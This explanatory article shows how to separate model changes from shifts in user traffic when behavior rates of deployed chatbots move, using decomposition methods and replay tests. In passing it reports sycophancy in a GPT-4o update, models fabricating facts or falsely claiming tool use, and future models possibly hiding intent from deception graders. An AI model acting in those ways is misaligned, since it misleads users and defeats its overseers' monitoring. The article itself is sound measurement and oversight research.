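# Separating model change from user change in the behavior statistics of deployed AI systems

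## Why a behavior rate can move while the model stays the same

A behavior rate is the share of an AI system's responses in live use that show a particular behavior, such as falsely claiming to have used a tool, encouraging dependence on the chatbot, or helping with something the developer forbids, according to a fixed labeling procedure. Companies that run large chatbots compute these rates from logged conversations and publish some of them in research papers or the safety documents that accompany a release. A rate can rise without the model getting worse, because it depends on what people send to the system as well as on how the system answers. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) reported in *Who's in Charge?* that a growing share of conversations in feedback data from Anthropic's chatbot Claude had the potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions, but they could not attribute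 the rise to any single cause.

### From logged conversations to a number

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, gives a clear example of how to measure a behavior rate. They sample uniformly from a period of ChatGPT traffic, so every eligible turn has the same chance of selection. A grader, which is a classifier and usually a language model with a fixed prompt, then labels the system's reply. Williams and colleagues use GPT-5 Thinking to check for twenty behaviors, only in the last reply of each sampled conversation. If K of the N sampled replies get the label for a behavior, its rate is K/N. Most of these behaviors are rare, so the paper gives rates per 100,000 turns.

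Suppose the grader flags 35 replies in a sample of 700,000, a rate of 5 per 100,000. Chance would typically move the count by about six (the square root of 35) from one sample to the next, which changes the rate by nearly one per 100,000. Chance alone could therefore explain a change from 5 to 5.5.

Sharma and colleagues count conversations instead of turns. A small model first screens out conversations irrelevant to the question, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rates the severity of the rest. The rate per conversation depends on how long conversations are. If each reply has a 0.1% chance of showing a behavior, independently of the others, a ten-reply conversation has about a 1% chance of containing it at least once, and a twenty-reply conversation about 2%. If people talked for twice as long, the rate per conversation would roughly double while the rate per turn stayed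 unchanged.

What K/N estimates can be written as

R(M, P) = Σₓ P(x) · r(M, x)

Here M is the deployed system, and x is one input, which consists of the user's latest message and the conversation that led up to it. P is the input distribution, which gives each possible input's share of traffic, so all the shares add to one. The term r(M, x) is the chance that M shows the behavior when it receives x. It is a chance because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input can get different replies. R(M, P) is the sum, written Σ, of each input's share multiplied by its chance, which makes it an average in which common inputs weigh more than rare ones.

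The second argument, P, is easy to forget because laboratory tests hold the prompts fixed. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a behavior metric, B(M), with the percentage of a given set of prompts on which a model shows the behavior. Its example is the share of emergency descriptions to which a medical chatbot responds by recommending immediate help. Every version of the chatbot is tested on the same descriptions, so B depends only on the model. In deployment, the prompts can vary, so the rate also depends on P.

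P matters more when the behavior is spread more unevenly over inputs, and the spread can be very uneven. Sharma and colleagues estimated that roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential (their term for the risk of distortion described above), compared with below 1% of conversations about software development. If a service had only these two subjects, with rates of 8% and 1%, and relationships made up a tenth of the conversations, the overall rate would be 0.10 × 8% + 0.90 × 1% = 1.7%. If relationships made up a fifth, it would be 2.4%. The rate would rise by about two fifths even though the system would answer every message exactly as before.

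### The system, the inputs and the measurement

M covers more than the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. It includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places ahead of the conversation), the tools the model can call, the filters around it and the default settings. Any of these can change the replies while the weights stay the same. A clear case comes from Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, on complaints in the spring of 2026 that the company's coding assistant had declined. Anthropic found three causes:

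- On March 4 it had lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks before it answers.
- From March 26 a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once sat idle for more than an hour.
- On April 16 it had added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of replies.

The programmer Willison (2026) concluded that the fault was in the harness, the software that surrounds the models, and not in the models themselves. Developers who used Claude through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected, so a behavior rate computed from their traffic would not have shown the problem. Within Claude Code, each change affected a different slice of traffic on its own schedule, and Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish the reports from normal variation in user feedback.

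The effects of weights and system prompt can also be hard to separate in a single incident. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. Willison (2025) quotes Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI, who attributed this to a system message with unintended effects. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a few days later, attributed it mainly to training, particularly a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The two accounts are compatible, since both the prompt and the training shaped the responses users received. Which was responsible doesn't matter for R(M, P), because both belong to M, though it matters a good deal to the engineer who has to repair the system.

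The inputs are the second thing that can change. Machine learning calls this covariate drift. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) defines it by the condition Pₜ(X) ≠ Pᵤ(X), meaning that the distribution of inputs at time t differs from that at time u. Its example is a business that makes predictions about its customers from socio-economic factors while the demographics of its customer base change. In pure covariate drift, the inputs change but the relation between input and outcome does not. For a chatbot, that means P has changed and r(M, x) is the same for every x.

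A general-purpose chatbot's behavior rate can move without any change to the model because different people arrive or people bring different tasks. People may also phrase the same task differently, and "is this a good plan?" invites flattery more than "what is wrong with this plan?" does. Or they may write at the end of a long, emotional conversation instead of at the start of a new one. Williams and colleagues list new applications, world events, new connections to outside software and seasonal patterns among the things that shift usage. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that in Anthropic's data on Claude.ai, personal use grew from 35% to 42% of the total while coursework fell from 19% to 12%. Tasks can also leave a service. Anthropic (2026), in the March edition of its Economic Index, a recurring report on how people use Claude, describes coding work as moving out of Claude.ai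 and into more automated workflows. The remaining usage is then less technical on average, even if the remaining users do nothing differently.

The remaining cause is a change in measurement, which can move the reported rate even when the model and its users stay the same. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 replies show a behavior. A grader that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.05% of the other replies gives a rate of about 90 + 50 = 140 per 100,000. If a new grader also catches 90% but wrongly flags only 0.02%, the rate falls to about 90 + 20 = 110, which looks like an improvement of about a fifth. When a behavior is rare, replies without it far outnumber replies with it, so a small change in the false-positive rate can outweigh a real change in behavior.

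The rule for choosing conversations matters as much as the grader. Williams and colleagues analyze only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and they exclude temporary chats, employees, enterprise customers and conversations with attached files. Their rates describe only the conversations that remain. If a new privacy setting led cautious users to withdraw their data, the sample would change and the published rate might change with it, even if everyone kept using ChatGPT as before. Sharma and colleagues point out another problem with their own sample of rated conversations. As models become more capable, users may have fewer obvious failures to complain about, so other kinds of conversation would make up a larger share of the ratings.

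### One grader for both periods

A change in a behavior rate can be divided between the system and its inputs only if both periods are measured the same way. That requires regrading the logged conversations from both periods with the same grader, meaning the same underlying model and prompt, and the same sampling rule. Last year's published figure can't be compared with this year's if the method has changed in between. For example, Anthropic (2026) introduced a new classifier, a higher sampling rate and other changes in the June edition of the Economic Index. Sharma and colleagues applied the same classifier and prompts to every month they studied. OpenAI revised its graders after publishing test scores for GPT-5, and Williams and colleagues recomputed those scores before comparing them with later models' scores.

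Regrading requires the old conversations, which developers do not keep forever. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude.ai conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues used conversations that users had rated, which the company keeps longer. This gave them a consistent series, but the sample differs from general traffic and may overrepresent problematic exchanges.

A grader's accuracy can change even when the grader itself doesn't. If it tends to mistake fiction for sincere statements, its false alarms will rise when more people write fiction. How well it detects a behavior can also depend on the model. Williams and colleagues give their graders the model's written reasoning when they look for deception, and they warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intent. A grader with an unchanged prompt would then detect fewer of the newer model's lies, and the measured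 rate would fall even if the model lied just as often. Using the same grader for every period removes the crudest error, and hand-checking a sample of its labels from each period is the obvious way to look for these subtler ones.

### What changes at a launch

When a new version launches, people most want to know whether the model got worse, but this is hard to tell because the users may change in the same week. News coverage may bring in people who had never tried the product, and existing users may try tasks at which the old version failed. Statisticians call this confounding, which means that two possible causes change together and their effects cannot be separated using the outcome alone. Sharma and colleagues suggest that releases may change which users engage with Claude, which of them leave feedback and how they behave. They also expect different models to attract different populations.

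In the imaginary service with two subjects, the rate rose from 1.7% before the launch to 2.4% after it. All three of the later rows in this table fit the 2.4% figure, so a before-and-after comparison of the rate cannot distinguish between them.

| Situation | Share of relationship conversations | Rate in those | Rate in software conversations | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | 10% | 8% | 1% | 1.7% |
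| After: only the public changed | 20% | 8% | 1% | 2.4% |
| After: only the system changed | 10% | 11.3% | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| After: better system, different public | 33% | 6% | 0.6% | 2.4% |

In the last row, the new system shows the unwanted behavior less often on both subjects, but the overall rate still rises because much more of the traffic is now on the subject where the behavior is common.

The logs before the launch give R(M₀, P₀), and the logs afterwards give R(M₁, P₁). To separate the two changes, we would also want the rate of the new system on the old inputs, R(M₁, P₀), or of the old system on the new inputs, R(M₀, P₁). If one system completely replaces the other on a single day, the logs provide neither. Restricting the analysis to periods between launches only partly helps, because a period under one model name may still contain several systems. Williams and colleagues note that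 changes to the system prompt confound their week-by-week rates within a single deployment.

### New users and changed habits

P can change because the population changes or because the same people change their habits. Aggregate figures do not distinguish these causes. The growth of personal use on Claude.ai could have come from newcomers with personal questions, or from people who first came for help with work and later began to ask about their private lives.

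Users' habits seem to develop with practice. Anthropic's March Economic Index reports that long-standing users attempt higher-value tasks and are more likely to get successful responses, and attributes this to the habits and strategies they have built up. But comparing long-standing and new users at one moment is weak evidence of learning by itself, because people who signed up early may have been more skilled from the beginning, and those who got poor results may have left.

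If vulnerable people have started using the system, the developer needs to find out who they are and what they need. If long-standing users are confiding more than they used to, the developer needs to find out whether the system encouraged them to, because the model's behavior would then have partly caused the apparent change in inputs.

### Why the cause matters

The right remedy depends on what changed. If the weights are at fault, the developer can retrain the model or return to an earlier one. Retraining is the wrong fix for a faulty prompt or setting. Anthropic repaired Claude Code by restoring the effort level, fixing the bug and deleting the line. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI edited the system prompt on a Sunday night to limit the damage and began a full rollback on the Monday. But a rollback could not reverse another change OpenAI described in the same post. People had begun to use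 ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI had not seen as much even a year earlier. A change like that calls for safeguards suited to the new use, such as tests that cover it and better responses to people in distress, even if the model worked well for the previous year's users.

A rise in the rate matters even when a change in users caused it, because a chatbot that confirms someone's delusion harms that person whether or not the model has changed. The total number of such conversations is the rate multiplied by the volume of traffic, and it depends on both the system and its inputs. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the 0.076% rate they measured for severe reality distortion potential, a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 76,000 such conversations daily. The rate and the total can move in opposite directions. If the two-subject service has 1,000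 conversations, 100 about relationships and 900 about software, the expected number with the behavior is 8 + 9 = 17. If half the software conversations then move elsewhere, 550 conversations remain and the expected number falls to 12.5, while the rate rises from 1.7% to 2.3%.

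## Splitting a change into a model part and an input part

The two rates that the logs supply around a launch and the two that they lack fit in a table:

| | Old inputs (P₀) | New inputs (P₁) |
|---|---|---|
| Old system (M₀) | R(M₀, P₀), in the logs | R(M₀, P₁), not in the logs |
| New system (M₁) | R(M₁, P₀), not in the logs | R(M₁, P₁), in the logs |

The two crossed cells describe services that never existed. Demographers use the same arithmetic on births and deaths, but they can only calculate such cells, because they can't make the population of 1940 have children at 1988 rates. A developer that has kept its old conversations can run them through the new model and count how often the behavior occurs. If it has also kept the old model, it can run today's conversations through that. One experiment with image generators filled all four cells. For now, we assume that good estimates of all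 four are available.

### Three parts that add up

The model effect at the old inputs is R(M₁, P₀) − R(M₀, P₀), the step down the left-hand column. The input effect at the old model is R(M₀, P₁) − R(M₀, P₀), the step along the top row. These two seldom add up to the whole change. Subtracting both from R(M₁, P₁) − R(M₀, P₀) leaves a remainder, the interaction:

interaction = R(M₁, P₁) − R(M₁, P₀) − R(M₀, P₁) + R(M₀, P₀)

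It follows that

total change = model effect at old inputs + input effect at old model + interaction

This equation holds for any four numbers, so it is not evidence of anything by itself. The evidence depends entirely on how well the developer has estimated the crossed cells. *The changing epidemiology of infection-associated mortality in Alzheimer's disease* applies such a split to the difference in deaths between women and men, and notes that its split is arithmetic and does not by itself identify a mechanism.

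The interaction is easier to understand once requests fall into categories. Write p₀(k) and p₁(k) for the share of category k in the old and new traffic, r₀(k) and r₁(k) for the old and new systems' rates within it, and Δ for new minus old. Then

model effect at old inputs = Σₖ p₀(k) · Δr(k)

input effect at old model = Σₖ Δp(k) · r₀(k)

interaction = Σₖ Δp(k) · Δr(k)

The interaction multiplies each category's change in share by its change in rate, so a category contributes only if both have changed. If the new system changes every category's rate by the same number of percentage points, the interaction is zero, because the gains and losses in share cancel. The formulas assume that each category contains the same kind of requests in both periods, and this assumption can be badly wrong.

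### A rate that rises although no category got worse

Take a service with two kinds of request, coding and personal.

| | Coding | Personal |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests before | 80% | 20% |
| Share of requests after | 50% | 50% |
| Old model's rate | 1% | 6% |
| New model's rate | 1% | 4% |

The four cells are:

- old model, old mix: 0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 6% = 2.0%
- new model, new mix: 0.50 × 1% + 0.50 × 4% = 2.5%
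- new model, old mix: 0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 4% = 1.6%
- old model, new mix: 0.50 × 1% + 0.50 × 6% = 3.5%

The overall rate rises from 2.0% to 2.5%, even though the new model is as good as the old one on coding requests and better on personal ones. The model effect at the old mix is 1.6 − 2.0 = −0.4 points, and the input effect at the old model is 3.5 − 2.0 = +1.5 points. These add up to +1.1 points, but the actual change is +0.5, so the interaction is −0.6. It comes entirely from the personal requests. Of every 100 requests, 30 more are now personal, and the new model is two percentage points less likely to show the behavior on each of them, which results in 0.6 fewer cases.

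The size of the model effect depends on whether it is measured on the old users' inputs or the new users'. If the model changes first, the rate goes from 2.0% to 1.6% and then to 2.5%, so the model effect is −0.4 percentage points and the input effect is +0.9. If the users change first, the rate goes from 2.0% to 3.5% and then to 2.5%, so the input effect is +1.5 points and the model effect is −1.0. Both orders account for the full 0.5-point rise with no interaction term left over, because the effect of the second change includes the interaction. But the model effect is two and a half times as large when the users change first.

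Some researchers fix the order in advance. Feng, Singh and colleagues (*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, 2024) consider an algorithm that predicts which patients will return to hospital and does worse on heart-failure patients than on patients in general. They replace the general population's distributions with those of the heart-failure patients one at a time, first for baseline variables such as demographics, then for the remaining inputs given those variables, and finally for the outcome given all the inputs. Each step starts where the last one ended, so the parts add up to the total difference in performance. A fixed order is reasonable if events happened in that order, but the order is often unclear at a launch.

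Sampling error also affects these estimates, especially the interaction, which combines four of them. With 10,000 independently sampled replies per cell, the standard error is about 0.2 points for the model effect of −0.4 and about 0.3 points for the interaction of −0.6. Sending the same requests to both systems usually cancels some of this error.

### From death rates to wages

The method comes from demography. A country with many old people can have a higher death rate than a younger country that is healthier at every age, so a comparison of the two overall rates misleads. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, describe how Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, dealt with this in 1955. She gave a three-component version, with an interaction, and a two-component version without one. The two-component version values each change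 in rate at the average of the two shares, and each change in share at the average of the two rates:

averaged model effect = Σₖ ½[p₀(k) + p₁(k)] · Δr(k)

averaged input effect = Σₖ Δp(k) · ½[r₀(k) + r₁(k)]

In the example, only the personal rate changed. It fell 2 points, and the average personal share is 35%, so the averaged model effect is −0.7 points. Coding lost 30 points of share at an average rate of 1%, and personal requests gained 30 points at an average rate of 5%, so the input effect is −0.3 + 1.5 = +1.2 points. The two effects add up to +0.5 points.

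In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder, neither of whom knew Kitagawa's work, published a regression version for differences in pay. They fitted a separate linear regression to each group, so a group's average wage equals the sum of its average characteristics, each multiplied by a coefficient, such as the amount a year of schooling adds to pay. The gap in average pay then divides into a part due to different characteristics and a part due to different coefficients. Oaxaca, who compared men and women, interpreted the second part as an estimate of discrimination. For a chatbot, the characteristics would be features of the requests, and the coefficients would describe how the system responds to them.

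Oaxaca and Sierminska show that the two methods give identical answers when the outcome is yes or no, the characteristics are mutually exclusive categories, the regressions use ordinary least squares and both methods use the same reference weights. A behavior label on categorized requests fits that description. The regression version is more useful for continuous features, such as conversation length. Kitagawa's version has the advantage of needing only shares and rates, so if a developer published a table like the one above, outsiders could repeat the calculation without seeing any conversations.

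### For and against the average

Kitagawa's average is also the mean of the two routes, which is (−0.4 − 1.0)/2 = −0.7 for the model and (1.5 + 0.9)/2 = +1.2 for the inputs. It is therefore a case of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what several players earn together. Each player receives the average of what they add over every order in which the players could join. Here the players are the change of model and the change of inputs, which can join in only two orders.

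The main argument for the rule is that nothing depends on an arbitrary choice of starting point. *A new method to attribute differences in total deaths between groups* compares two older methods from mortality research and finds that both give different answers when the reference population changes, because they allocate the interactions unevenly. The averaged parts merely change sign if one swaps the two periods. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, list four properties that only this rule combines:

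- The contributions add up to the total.
- The order of the factors makes no difference.
- A factor that never affects the outcome gets zero.
- The contributions scale and add in the same way as the outcomes.

Das Gupta's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* (1993), a manual for the US Census Bureau, defends the average with an example. The American birth rate fell by 3.536 per 1,000 people between 1940 and 1988. With 1940 as the standard, falling birth rates within age and sex groups account for 2.940 of this and the changing age and sex structure for 0.620. Together they exceed the total by 0.024. With averages the parts are 2.928 and 0.608, which add up to the total. Das Gupta sees no reason to favor 1940, and he quotes Kitagawa's argument that rates and composition both change throughout a period and tend to affect each other, so the period's average composition is a logical weight.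 He also says that sharing out the interaction does not alter the relative importance of the factors. In his example the interaction is under 1% of the change, so sharing it out makes little difference. In the chatbot example the interaction is larger than the whole change, and averaging takes the model effect from −0.4 to −0.7.

Someone who sees only the averaged parts, −0.7 and +1.2, can't tell that the new model's benefit depends on who is using it. Audoly and colleagues work through a case in which one factor has no effect unless another is present, yet averaging still assigns it half of their joint effect. The −0.7 is also the new model's benefit to a service with 35% personal requests, a mix that this service may have had for a day or not at all, so it doesn't correspond to any decision that anyone had to make. Percentages are even more confusing when the parts have opposite signs.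 Here the model would account for −140% of the rise and the inputs for 240%. Publishing all four cells is better, and readers can compute the average from them if they want it.

### Matching the comparison to the decision

Most practical questions need only two of the cells, or one.

| Question | Rates to use | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Should the new model replace the old one for present users? | R(M₁, P₀) against R(M₀, P₀) | 1.6% against 2.0% |
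| Why did the rate rise after the launch? | R(M₀, P₁) against both observed rates | 3.5% against 2.0% and 2.5% |
| Would going back to the old model help now? | R(M₀, P₁) against R(M₁, P₁) | 3.5% against 2.5% |
| How much harm should we expect? | The new model's rate on the expected inputs, multiplied by volume | 2.5% if the new mix persists |

When deciding whether to release a new model, the developer compares it with the old one on the same inputs, normally the current ones. The new model does better in the example. If the developer expects its users to change, it should repeat the comparison on the mix of inputs it expects, since a model that is better for current users can be worse for later ones.

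The cell for the old model on the new mix is the useful one for explaining a past rise. The rate would have reached 3.5% under the old model, so the change in inputs more than accounts for the rise, and the new model made the rise smaller. This explanation assumes that the inputs would have changed anyway. If the new model attracted the personal requests, keeping the old one might have left the rate near 2.0%.

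A forecast of harm uses the new model's rate on future inputs, not the model effect. The 1.6% figure from the release decision was too low for this purpose, since it implies 16,000 cases per million replies and the service had 25,000 per million after the launch. If personal requests grew further, to 60%, the new model's rate would be 0.40 × 1% + 0.60 × 4% = 2.8%, or 28,000 cases per million.

### Ratios for rare behaviors

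Differences in percentage points are awkward for rare behaviors. A fall of 0.002 points sounds like nothing, but if the rate was 5 per 100,000 it is a fall of 40%. Division works as well as subtraction:

R(M₁, P₁) / R(M₀, P₀) = model ratio × input ratio × interaction ratio

The model ratio is R(M₁, P₀) / R(M₀, P₀) and the input ratio is R(M₀, P₁) / R(M₀, P₀). The interaction ratio, R(M₁, P₁) · R(M₀, P₀) / [R(M₁, P₀) · R(M₀, P₁)], makes the product of the three equal the total change, R(M₁, P₁) / R(M₀, P₀). In the example this gives 1.25 = 0.80 × 1.75 × 0.89, and the ratios would be the same if every rate were a thousand times smaller. To average the two orders, we multiply each part's ratio in one order by its ratio in the other and take the square root, which gives about 0.76 for the model and 1.65 for the inputs.

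An interaction that appears when effects are measured as differences can disappear when they are measured as ratios. Suppose the behavior is rare, with rates of 1 and 6 per 100,000 on coding and personal requests, and a new model halves both. With the same change of mix, the overall rate per 100,000 is 2 with the old model and old mix, 1 with only the model changed, 3.5 with only the mix changed, and 1.75 with both changed. The interaction is −0.75 per 100,000 in differences but exactly 1 in ratios, where 1 means no interaction, because the new model halves the rate whatever the mix. Ratios work less well for common behaviors, since a rate of 60% cannot double.

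Small counts make ratios unreliable. If two equally large samples each contain about 35 flagged replies, chance alone can plausibly produce a ratio from about 0.6 to 1.6. If the sample in a denominator contains no flagged replies, the ratio is undefined.

### When many things shift at once

The inputs can change in topic, conversation length and phrasing at the same time. In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) apply the Shapley value to that kind of problem. They take a fixed model whose average error differs between two settings, a source and a target, and treat each distribution in the data as a player, such as the distribution of patients' ages or of vital signs given age. For every subset of players, they give those distributions their target form, leave the others in their source form, and estimate the model's error by weighting the source examples. Each distribution's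 share of the change is its average contribution over all orders in which the distributions could be switched from source to target. Two players require four error estimates and ten require 1,024, so larger problems require approximations.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. They removed some of the older patients from the Midwestern training data to create a known shift, then applied the model to patients from the South. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this to age. When they added older patients to the training data and retrained the model, the deterioration shrank by 36.6%. The method therefore detected the shift they had created, but a single partly artificial case can't show how accurate its other attributions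 are.

The method also requires a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the same change in a model's error could come from a shift in the input, if the input causes the outcome, or from a shift in the outcome, if the outcome causes the input. The size of the change is therefore not enough to identify its source. Similarly, in chatbot logs, personal conversations may run longer because they are personal, or long conversations may become personal as they go on. How a change is divided between topic and length depends on which is true.

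Zhang and colleagues hold the model fixed and let the data change, but at a launch the model changes too. The Shapley formula allows a developer to add the system as another player. With three players (the system, the topic mix, and the length of conversations given the topic), there would be six orders and eight cells, and the logs cover two of those cells.

*SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the model fixed but does not use a causal graph. It explains why the model's average prediction has changed, for instance why a bank's model now approves more loans. It attributes the change to shifts in the shares of subgroups, such as the proportion of applicants with jobs and, among those, the proportion who earn under $50,000. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, defines the subgroups. If the model is itself a single tree, shifts in these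 shares explain the whole change. For other models there is an "unexplained" term, because the average prediction inside a subgroup can move when the people in it change.

### Finer categories can change the answer

The size of the unexplained term for a given shift depends on how the subgroups are defined. Bewley and colleagues applied their method to a model of breast cancer diagnoses that combined 100 trees, each of which defined its own subgroups. The least informative tree left 31.2% of the change unexplained, and the best left 0.4%. They could attribute the remainder to the data because the model was fixed. If the model changes too, changes in the requests within a category look the same as changes in the model.

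To see how much this can matter, divide the personal requests in the two-category example into practical and emotional ones:

| | Coding | Practical | Emotional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share before | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Share after | 50% | 41.7% | 8.3% |
| Old model's rate | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| New model's rate | 1% | 3% | 9% |

Combining the last two columns reproduces the earlier figures, with personal requests growing from 20% to 50% of the total and their rate falling from 6% to 4%. The overall rate still rises from 2.0% to 2.5%. But with the finer categories, the two models behave identically, so the model effect is zero and the inputs account for the entire rise. The rate on personal requests fell because users asked many more practical questions, which seldom provoke the behavior. With only two categories, the developer would have wrongly attributed that fall to a better model.

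Adding categories does not always help. Das Gupta warns that the part assigned to rates does not always shrink as one adds factors, so the answer may fluctuate instead of settling. More categories also mean fewer replies in each. If 10,000 graded replies fall evenly into 500 categories, each has 20, and at a rate of 2% most will contain no flagged reply. Some categories will occur in only one of the two periods, a problem that Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky address in *Diagnosing model performance under distribution shift*. Putting the same individual requests to both models avoids the choice of categories, because both models then receive the same mix of requests.

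## Asking every version the same fixed prompts

A developer can compare versions of a system by running each one on a frozen replay set, a fixed list of prompts or longer conversation openings. Any difference between two versions' rates on the set comes from the systems, apart from chance and changes in the grader. If the set is a random sample of the old traffic, the difference estimates R(M₁, P₀) − R(M₀, P₀), the model effect at the old inputs. Estimating the other crossed cell, R(M₀, P₁), requires a second set drawn from the new traffic and an old model that still runs.

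### Building and running the set

The developer builds the fixed set of prompts by drawing requests at random from live traffic, over a period long enough to include weekends and other regular variation. The rate of a behavior on hand-written questions has no known relation to its rate in live use, though such questions are easier to collect. Each prompt includes everything the system had received at that point, including earlier messages, and nobody edits the set once it is final.

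The developer also stores the settings for each run: the system prompt, tools, filters, length limits and temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Running each version with the settings it has in service measures the effect of the whole release, while running all versions with the same settings measures the effect of the weights alone.

A replay set run under only one setting, such as with reasoning on, can miss a change completely. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained copies of a small open model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the copies reasoned before answering, their answers looked no worse than those of a copy trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the copies behaved steadily worse as the harmful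 share grew.

Each version then answers every prompt several times, because a single reply is partly luck. One grader labels all the replies, ideally without knowing which version wrote them. For prompt i, let y₀(i) and y₁(i) be the shares of the old and new systems' replies that the grader flags. With n prompts, the estimated model effect is the average difference:

(1/n) · Σᵢ [y₁(i) − y₀(i)]

Kaplan also runs a null test, which compares two samples of replies from the same model. The difference between them should be close to zero, and its actual size shows how much noise to expect. Without this test, it is hard to tell whether a rise from 0.4% to 0.9% is more than noise.

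### How many prompts are enough

Suppose the old system shows a behavior on 2.0% of requests and the new one on 1.6%. Only 2.5% of requests can provoke it. On those, the old system shows it 80% of the time and the new one 64%. If each system answers every prompt once, the expected results are:

| | New system shows it | New system does not |
|---|---|---|
| Old system shows it | 1.28% | 0.72% |
| Old system does not | 0.32% | 97.68% |

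The 0.4-point improvement is 0.72 − 0.32. Prompts on which the two systems behave alike contribute nothing to it. With separate samples, one system may happen to get more of the provoking requests than the other, which adds noise. The squared standard error of the difference is

separate samples: [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / n = 0.0353 / n

shared prompts: [b + c − (b − c)²] / n = 0.0104 / n

Here n is the number of prompts each system answers, p₀ and p₁ are the two rates, b is the share of prompts on which only the old system shows the behavior, and c is the share on which only the new one does. For an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the standard error must be about 0.14 points. That takes about 17,300 prompts per system with separate samples, or about 5,100 if both systems answer the same prompts.

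Sharing prompts reduces the number of replies needed more when the behavior is concentrated in certain prompts. If every request had the same 2.0% chance of provoking it in the old system and 1.6% in the new one, sharing the prompts would make no difference. With five replies to each prompt, about 1,260 prompts would be enough in the example, but each system would have to write about 6,300 replies instead of 5,100. Repeating prompts therefore makes sense when prompts are scarce. Rewording prompts doesn't replace adding new ones, because a model tends to answer the rewordings alike. Kaplan writes six versions of most questions but treats each set of six as one independent unit.

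Rare behaviors need far larger prompt sets. Detecting a fall from 5 to 2.5 per 100,000 takes about 940,000 prompts per system if each system gets a separate sample. If a few requests provoke the behavior 80% of the time in the old system and 40% in the new one, giving both systems the same prompts reduces this to about 440,000. A small set may also miss a rare behavior entirely. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, calculate that a behavior with a true rate of about 3 per 100,000 has a 95% chance of appearing in 100,000 replies. By the same arithmetic, 10,000 replies with no flags are good evidence only against rates above about 30 per 100,000.

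Developers can use fewer prompts if they choose ones likely to provoke the behavior, but the results can mislead. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts evaluations use real prompts that previously led to misbehavior. Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which the live rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 and found that these evaluations predicted the direction of the change in only seven. Selecting prompts this way also biases the comparison between models. If the old model failed once on every prompt in the set, some of those failures were due to chance, and it would do better on a second attempt. A new model that is no better will therefore look like an improvement unless the developer also runs the old one again. It is safer to oversample the risky kinds of request by a known factor and then weight the results to match the mix of requests in live use.

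### A test that can stop early

A developer should be able to detect a large change without the full sample. But if the developer checks the results every day and stops at the first significant difference, each check adds another chance of a false alarm. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that allows checking at any time.

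Both systems answer each prompt, and a scoring function gives each reply a number between 0 and 1, such as its toxicity. An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the two systems' scores differ. Each prompt multiplies the wealth by

[1 + φ(s) − φ(s′)] / exp(ε)

where s and s′ are the scores of the baseline and current systems. The function φ is a neural network trained on the earlier prompts to find whatever separates the two systems' scores, and ε is the tolerance. If the systems differ by no more than the tolerance, the wealth does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore stop and report a change as soon as it does. If the systems do differ and the wealth grows by 1% per prompt, this takes about 300 prompts.

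The 5% guarantee assumes that each new prompt is an independent draw from the same distribution and that the network's outputs stay within fixed limits. The test is sure to detect a real change eventually only if the network also learns well enough to make winning bets. The auditor needs a suitable scoring function and replies from both systems to every prompt. Getting those replies is a problem if the developer has retired the baseline and kept too few of its replies.

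The tolerance limits the distance between the two systems' scores, where distance is the largest gap in average φ that any permitted network could produce. Richter and colleagues suggest basing the tolerance on a change the auditor considers harmless. In one experiment they used 0.0038, the distance between the open model Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings. In another, on translation, they used 0.0072, the distance between Llama 3 with plain prompts and Llama 3 with prompts that included worked examples.

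One experiment, with the tolerance set to zero, used versions of three small open models whose safety training had been deliberately removed. For Llama 3, the test detected even the least altered versions in almost 80% of runs of 2,000 prompts, and more altered versions took fewer prompts to detect. The false alarm rate stayed below 5%. In the translation experiment, the test nearly always distinguished Llama 3 from a stronger multilingual model within 100 prompts.

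Hundreds of prompts were enough because every reply had a graded score. Yes-or-no labels for rare behaviors contain much less information. With such labels, the distance is always smaller than the difference between the two rates, so a tolerance of 0.0038 allows any change below 380 per 100,000. Fabricated facts, the most common behavior that Williams and colleagues measured in GPT-5.4's live traffic, occurred at 322 per 100,000, so they could disappear without exceeding that tolerance. The test also doesn't estimate how much a rate has changed. Richter and colleagues see it as a screening tool before a fuller evaluation and warn that it is not designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors.

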